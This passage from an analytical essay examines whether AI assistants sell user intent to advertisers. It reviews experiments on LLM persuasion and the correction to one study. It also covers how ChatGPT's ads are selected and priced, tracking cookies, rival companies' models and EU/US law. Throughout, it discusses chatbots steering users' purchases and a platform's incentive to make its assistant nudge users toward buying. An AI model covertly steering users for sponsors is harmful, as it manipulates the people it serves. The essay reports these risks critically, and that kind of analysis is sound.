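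This limits what the experiment can show about the intention economy. Every participant had come to choose a book, so the chatbot only filled a gap in a plan, in Bratman's sense, that they already had. In the film example, the cinema needs someone to form a new plan.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, combined people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with records of their web browsing. When an assistant recommended a brand that a user had not recently looked at, the user had a 7.2% chance of searching for it on Google within a week, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. The rate of visits to shops' pages for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Similar brands that the assistant had not named barely gained. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that measures this kind of influence, and they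 did not observe purchases. They also did not assign recommendations at random, so some users may already have been leaning towards the brand when they asked. The increase is far smaller than the effect in the book experiment, as one would expect when people are free to ignore the advice.

### Does knowing the person help?

In Chaudhary and Penn's account, an assistant steers well because it knows its user. An earlier experiment on political and social opinions seemed to support this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents were told the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with it were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was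 a person who didn't have them. This is an increase in the odds, not in the number of people persuaded. Leaving aside ties, GPT-4 with these facts was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time.

That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of personalisation. The original paper reported a significant advantage in this second comparison, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this was a calculation error. Personalisation raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. With only 150 debates in each GPT-4 group, the experiment cannot settle whether the personal facts helped.

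A much larger study found that personalisation helped very little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, who rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Personalisation increased the shift in agreement by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising increased it by more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. One version of GPT-4o shifted people's views 3.5 points more than another that differed only in its later training. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

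Since the correction, the two studies no longer clearly disagree. Salvi's smaller experiment is compatible with anything from no benefit from personalisation to a large one, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured a small benefit precisely. Chaudhary and Penn can still argue that neither study gave a model months of personal conversations to draw on. There is also some evidence that personalisation matters more in marketing. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay.

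Even so, the results weaken the case that steering people depends on inferring what they intend. If a well-trained model can persuade strangers almost as well as it persuades people it has personal information about, a company could sell influence without collecting intimate signals, and an advertiser would have little reason to pay extra for them. The signals might still help in deciding whom to approach, and when.

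An experiment on political action suggests why. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. A company that knew who was already sympathetic could therefore focus on the people it was most likely to persuade to act. The assistant in the film example does the same when it picks someone who has already mentioned the film.

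The petition experiment also shows that opinions alone are a poor guide to what people will do. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy called "implementation intentions", a term psychologists use for deciding when, where and how to act, raised it by 21.2 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study, found that an AI system got people to give 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

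### Testing for a lasting change of plan

These experiments establish that a chatbot can change what people choose and do in the next few minutes. But most participants were paid for their attention, and they risked very little. Signing a petition takes a minute, and someone who regrets choosing a cheap eBook has lost little. Researchers have less evidence about what happens later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. This is evidence of a lasting change in attitudes, but not of a change in plans. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. That is closer to evidence of changed plans, but it relies on people's own accounts and did not involve a sponsor.

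In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) distinguish four levels of commercial influence: mentioning a product, framing information, redirecting what people do, and shaping their long-term preferences. They describe the evidence on the deeper levels as fragmentary. The book experiment tested the first two levels. Chaudhary and Penn's boldest claim, that an assistant can change which desires people want to act on, belongs to the fourth level.

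A direct test would follow several thousand regular users of an assistant for about six months. Each week, participants would record what they had decided to do, what they were considering and which habits they wanted to have. Before any promotion began, the assistant would estimate how likely each person was to make certain purchases. Researchers would compare its forecasts with forecasts based only on browsing history, and check both against bank records the participants had agreed to share.

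The researchers would then randomly assign users to four versions of the assistant. Two versions could draw on earlier conversations. One version with this memory and one without it would promote a sponsor's product, such as cinema tickets. A fifth group would use the neutral assistant without memory and see an ordinary labelled advertisement for the same product. Promotion would stop after three months, but the researchers would continue to keep records. They would use total spending on evenings out to tell whether the assistant had created new outings or only moved people from one cinema to another.

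The most important result would be whether promotion worked better with access to earlier conversations. If it worked equally well without them, signals of intent would add little to the assistant's power to persuade. If people still went to the cinema every week three months after the promotion ended, and said this was how they wanted to live, Chaudhary and Penn would have evidence for their higher-order claim. If they went back to their old habits, Taylor's comparison with advertising would look about right.

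Such a study would be expensive, and participants would have to agree to promotion that they might not recognise. It should therefore use only cheap, harmless products, so it would not show whether an assistant could change a decision about buying a house or how to vote. A company that runs a popular assistant could do most of the study with records it already has, and would not have to publish the results.

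## Is intent being sold through assistants?

OpenAI may already have the records for such a study. It has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026, and advertisers can send it data on what people buy afterwards. It has also published a good deal about how the ad system works, so outsiders can now compare the market Chaudhary and Penn describe with a real one.

### ChatGPT's advertising business

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links the company's later decision to show advertisements to its finances, as internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. Testing began in the United States on 9 February, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Adults on the Free plan or the cheap Go plan may see a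 labelled advertisement below an answer. More expensive plans have no advertisements, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages and lose features such as image generation.

Advertisers at first paid for ChatGPT ads per thousand views. By late March a reseller was offering a thousand views for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. On 5 May, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI announced that advertisers could bid for clicks instead. It argued that many conversations are "active and decision-oriented", so a click is a meaningful sign that the ad helped someone decide. It now suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

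ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue, which projects the current pace over a full year, rose from $100 million at the start of April, according to The Next Web (2026), to $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, reports that the expansion brought the total to 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The advertiser count includes those who tried it once and left. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year is less than a dollar per user.

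It is not yet clear how well the advertisements work. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relays three results that OpenAI released in October. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer than its benchmark for paid search. New customers made 67% of the extra purchases that the wellness brand Dose gained. Of the people who reached Portland Leather's site through ChatGPT advertisements, 93% had not visited before. Dose's result is the most useful because it estimates purchases that would not have happened otherwise. WeightWatchers' figure includes all customers credited to the advertisements, some of whom might have joined anyway. OpenAI also chose which results to publish. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, a few days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no such performance.

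### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI explained the process in a post on its *Engineering* news page on 21 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "We're bringing the twins" can end up close to an advertisement for family rooms, although the two share no words.
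2. The system looks for advertisements whose numbers are close to those of the conversation. It uses an approximate search, which is much faster than comparing every advertisement.
3. A language model with extra training for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes it as interpreting "multi-turn intent", meaning what someone wants over several messages.
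4. Other software checks each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and how likely the user is to engage with it. It also applies the advertiser's targeting and budget, and OpenAI's own policies.
5. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
6. A final check can block an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A separate model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below the answer.

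Advertisers influence the matching with "context hints", which describe the conversations they hope to appear in. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that the news site 404 Media tested this by buying two advertisements for its article about contractors who read ChatGPT conversations. In its hint, 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy, ChatGPT's own privacy or current technology. OpenAI treats such hints as guidance and does not promise an exact match. The advertiser describes an intention or interest in ordinary language, and OpenAI's model selects the users who seem to have it.

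The system that selects advertisements uses separate models and code from the one that writes the answer. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot change an answer and that ChatGPT cannot see an advertisement unless the user shares it. This design, if OpenAI keeps to it, rules out the film-ticket example, in which the assistant makes the sales pitch. But separate systems would not stop a company from training its assistant to encourage conversations that attract advertisers. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. Researchers could check whether the answers differ by asking the same shopping questions from Free accounts with and without advertisements.

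### Which data OpenAI uses

Accounts of what data the advertisements use differ partly because this depends on where users live and which settings they choose. Everywhere, the system uses the current conversation and basic details such as general location. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. OpenAI does not yet offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) may add to the confusion because it already describes them, though it makes them conditional on the user's consent.

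Advertisers can also upload their own lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to accounts. A list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, but advertisers can use a shorter list to exclude people. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* says that an advertiser can also multiply its maximum bid by anything from 0.1 to 10 for people on a list. For example, a shop could bid five times as much to reach previous customers. OpenAI advises against using these lists in the EEA and Switzerland while personalisation is unavailable there. It told 404 Media that it deletes the uploaded files, usually within 24 hours.

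OpenAI also receives data from advertisers' websites. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026), the security blogger Buchodi traced a cookie that OpenAI links to a person's ChatGPT account. When that person visits a site carrying OpenAI's measurement code, the browser sends OpenAI the cookie and details of the page. Buchodi found 936 advertisers' versions of the code across 1,029 web addresses. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes that nobody outside OpenAI has observed its servers match this data to an account. But OpenAI does tell users in its Europe privacy policy that it may receive information about their purchases from advertisers and use it to show more relevant advertisements. Its statement to users that advertisements rely on "information that stays within ChatGPT" is therefore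 incomplete.

Much less information goes the other way. OpenAI says it never sells user data and gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks. But a click can still reveal something about the person who made it. An advertiser can give each group of advertisements its own context hints and tracking link. A travel company could run one group for honeymoons and another for trips after a divorce. It would then know which group a visitor came from and could make a fair guess about their plans, although the guess would sometimes be wrong because the matching is loose. Search advertisers learn much the same from keywords.

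Some chatbots also leak signals of intent without selling them. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA, in which rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active. A chat's title often summarises what someone wants, so a tracking company that receives the title "Divorce lawyers in Leeds" has a signal of intent.

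### Why better inference pays

Suppose two advertisers want the space below the same answer. The first bids $2 per click, and the user has a 3% chance of clicking on its advertisement. The second bids only $1, but the user has an 8% chance of clicking. The value of each bid to the platform is the bid multiplied by the chance of a click:

First advertiser: $2 × 0.03 = 6 cents per showing

Second advertiser: $1 × 0.08 = 8 cents per showing

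The second advertiser wins despite bidding half as much, because its advertisement suits the user better. If it paid its full bid, the platform could expect to earn 8 cents. Steering that doubled the chance of a click would raise this to 16 cents.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The second advertiser would therefore pay 75 cents per click, since $0.75 × 0.08 matches the runner-up's 6 cents. The table uses this simplified rule for illustration; it is not OpenAI's formula.

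| What the platform does | Winner | Price per click | Expected revenue per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly assumes a 5% chance of a click for both | First advertiser | $1.00 | 3 cents |
| Estimates both chances correctly | Second advertiser | $0.75 | 6 cents |
| Steers the user, doubling both chances | Second advertiser | $0.75 | 12 cents |
| Steers the user towards the second advertiser only | Second advertiser | $0.375 | 6 cents |

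In this example, better inference doubles the platform's revenue without changing anyone's mind. Making the user more likely to click on any advertisement doubles it again. But favouring one advertiser earns the platform nothing extra if the auction takes the higher chance of a click into account, because that advertiser can then win at a lower price. The advertiser keeps the gain, at least until a competitor bids more. A platform with this kind of auction therefore has more reason to make its users keener to buy than to push one brand. This influence would be harder to spot than a biased recommendation, because no single product would benefit.

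### What other companies sell

In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks on an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent. OpenAI says that an advertiser sees the messages people send it directly, but not the rest of their chats. Like a good salesperson, the business can learn what a customer needs and persuade them. The most relevant study is the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a chatbot told to persuade was very effective even with a "Sponsored" label. Their participants had not chosen to speak to a seller, though, and people who click on an advertisement may be more wary.

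Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise what they see on Facebook and Instagram, including advertisements. It announced the change in October 2025, to take effect on 16 December, and gave the example of a chat about hiking that leads to advertisements for boots. The initial launch excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea, and Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics for this purpose. Advertisers still buy placements, but what users tell the assistant can affect the advertisements they see in other apps, where they may not connect the two.

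Doubao, an AI assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly earns a commission of about 12% on hotel bookings made through it. The hotel pays nothing if a user looks but doesn't book, so ByteDance bears that risk instead of the hotel. The commission on a $200 room would be $24, the price of six ad clicks at $4 each, so it would be cheaper for the hotel than paying for clicks if fewer than one click in six led to a booking.

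Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, said in February 2026 that it would not carry advertisements or let advertisers influence Claude's answers. It argued that an assistant helping a user who has trouble sleeping would explore the causes, but that advertising would also give it a reason to look for something to sell. The example resembles Chaudhary and Penn's overworked filmgoer. Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business customers, so it gives up less revenue by refusing advertisements than would a company with a billion users, most of whom pay nothing. It left open the possibility of changing the policy and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

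| Arrangement | What the buyer receives | What the buyer learns about a user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advertisement | A placement below a relevant answer | Only totals, unless the user clicks |
| Sponsored Agent | A conversation with a possible customer | Whatever the user tells the agent |
| Meta advertisement | A placement on Facebook or Instagram | Little, unless the user clicks |
| Doubao hotel booking | A completed sale | The details of the booking |
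| Claude | Nothing, as Anthropic sells no advertising | Nothing |

None of these companies openly sells the signal itself, as a record of what a named person intends. They have a good commercial reason not to, because a hotel that bought the record could contact the traveller directly and would not need to pay the assistant's owner the next time.

### Contextual advertising or a market in intent?

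Sceptics can point out that most of this looks familiar. Qiu and Mei reviewed the main platforms' official documents in May 2026 and found a "cautious convergent pattern" of labelled advertisements kept separate from the answer. Google fills the advertising space in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from existing Search and Shopping campaigns. In the EEA and Switzerland, ChatGPT's advertisements are strictly contextual, meaning they depend on the current conversation and not on a stored profile. Elsewhere they can draw on past chats, but websites have used stored profiles to target advertisements for years.

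Chaudhary and Penn could reply that inferred intent now helps to set a price. An advertiser describes the people it wants to reach, a language model assesses who fits, and an auction sets the price of reaching them. OpenAI has also said openly what makes this valuable, in a statement that Chaudhary and Penn did not have in 2024. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), it tells marketers that people explain their goals and constraints to ChatGPT "instead of entering a few keywords". It offers to make their advertisements useful in "the moments that spur discovery, shape decisions, and lead to purchase".

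The closest match to the idea of bidding "against possible futures" is an option that lets advertisers ask OpenAI to look for conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. The system must estimate what people will do after they click, and advertisers' reports help it improve. Academic studies have barely tested this kind of forecast, and OpenAI has not shown how accurate its own forecasts are. Google and Meta have long sold advertising on similar terms.

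The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can also bid for ChatGPT ad space through two brokers whose software already places advertisements across the web. This brings ChatGPT closer to real-time bidding, although OpenAI says its own system makes all the delivery decisions when advertisers buy through partners.

These facts support the Cambridge reading on inference and payment, but not on steering. Like search advertisers, ChatGPT's advertisers buy access to people who seem to want what they sell, but with a richer description of what each person wants. There is no good evidence that they can also buy influence over what ChatGPT says. Sponsored Agents come closer to steering, because a business pays for a persuasive conversation, but the user has to click first and knows that the agent has a sponsor.

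### What the law covers

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. OpenAI relies on consent for personalised advertisements and on its "legitimate interests" for generic ones, which still use the current conversation. The regulation also lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing and gives extra protection to information about matters such as health and politics. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from those topics. It remains unsettled how far a company can read an intimate conversation for advertising without asking, if it does not keep a profile.

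The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and explain the main reasons someone sees them. It also bans advertisements that use profiles built on sensitive data. But these rules apply to platforms that spread their users' posts to the public, and a private chat with an assistant does not fit that description well. Consumer law covers some of what these rules miss, because it prohibits hidden advertising and other misleading practices. An assistant that offered to book a film without revealing that a cinema had paid for the offer would probably break that law.

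Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Buying one unwanted cinema ticket would not be harmful enough. A year of unnecessary evenings out might do more damage to a person's finances, but someone would have to prove that the assistant had caused it.

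The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including advertising that people cannot recognise as advertising. California lets people opt out of businesses sharing their data for advertising based on their activity across different companies' services. That right applies when a shop sends OpenAI records of a customer's purchases, but not when OpenAI uses someone's ChatGPT conversations to choose advertisements within ChatGPT.

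EU and US rules are stronger against secrecy than against open persuasion. A company that labels its sponsored agent, obtains any necessary consent and tells no lies can still design the agent to be as persuasive as possible. Neither EU nor US law places a general duty on the company behind an assistant to put users' interests ahead of its own, as doctors and lawyers must do for their patients and clients.
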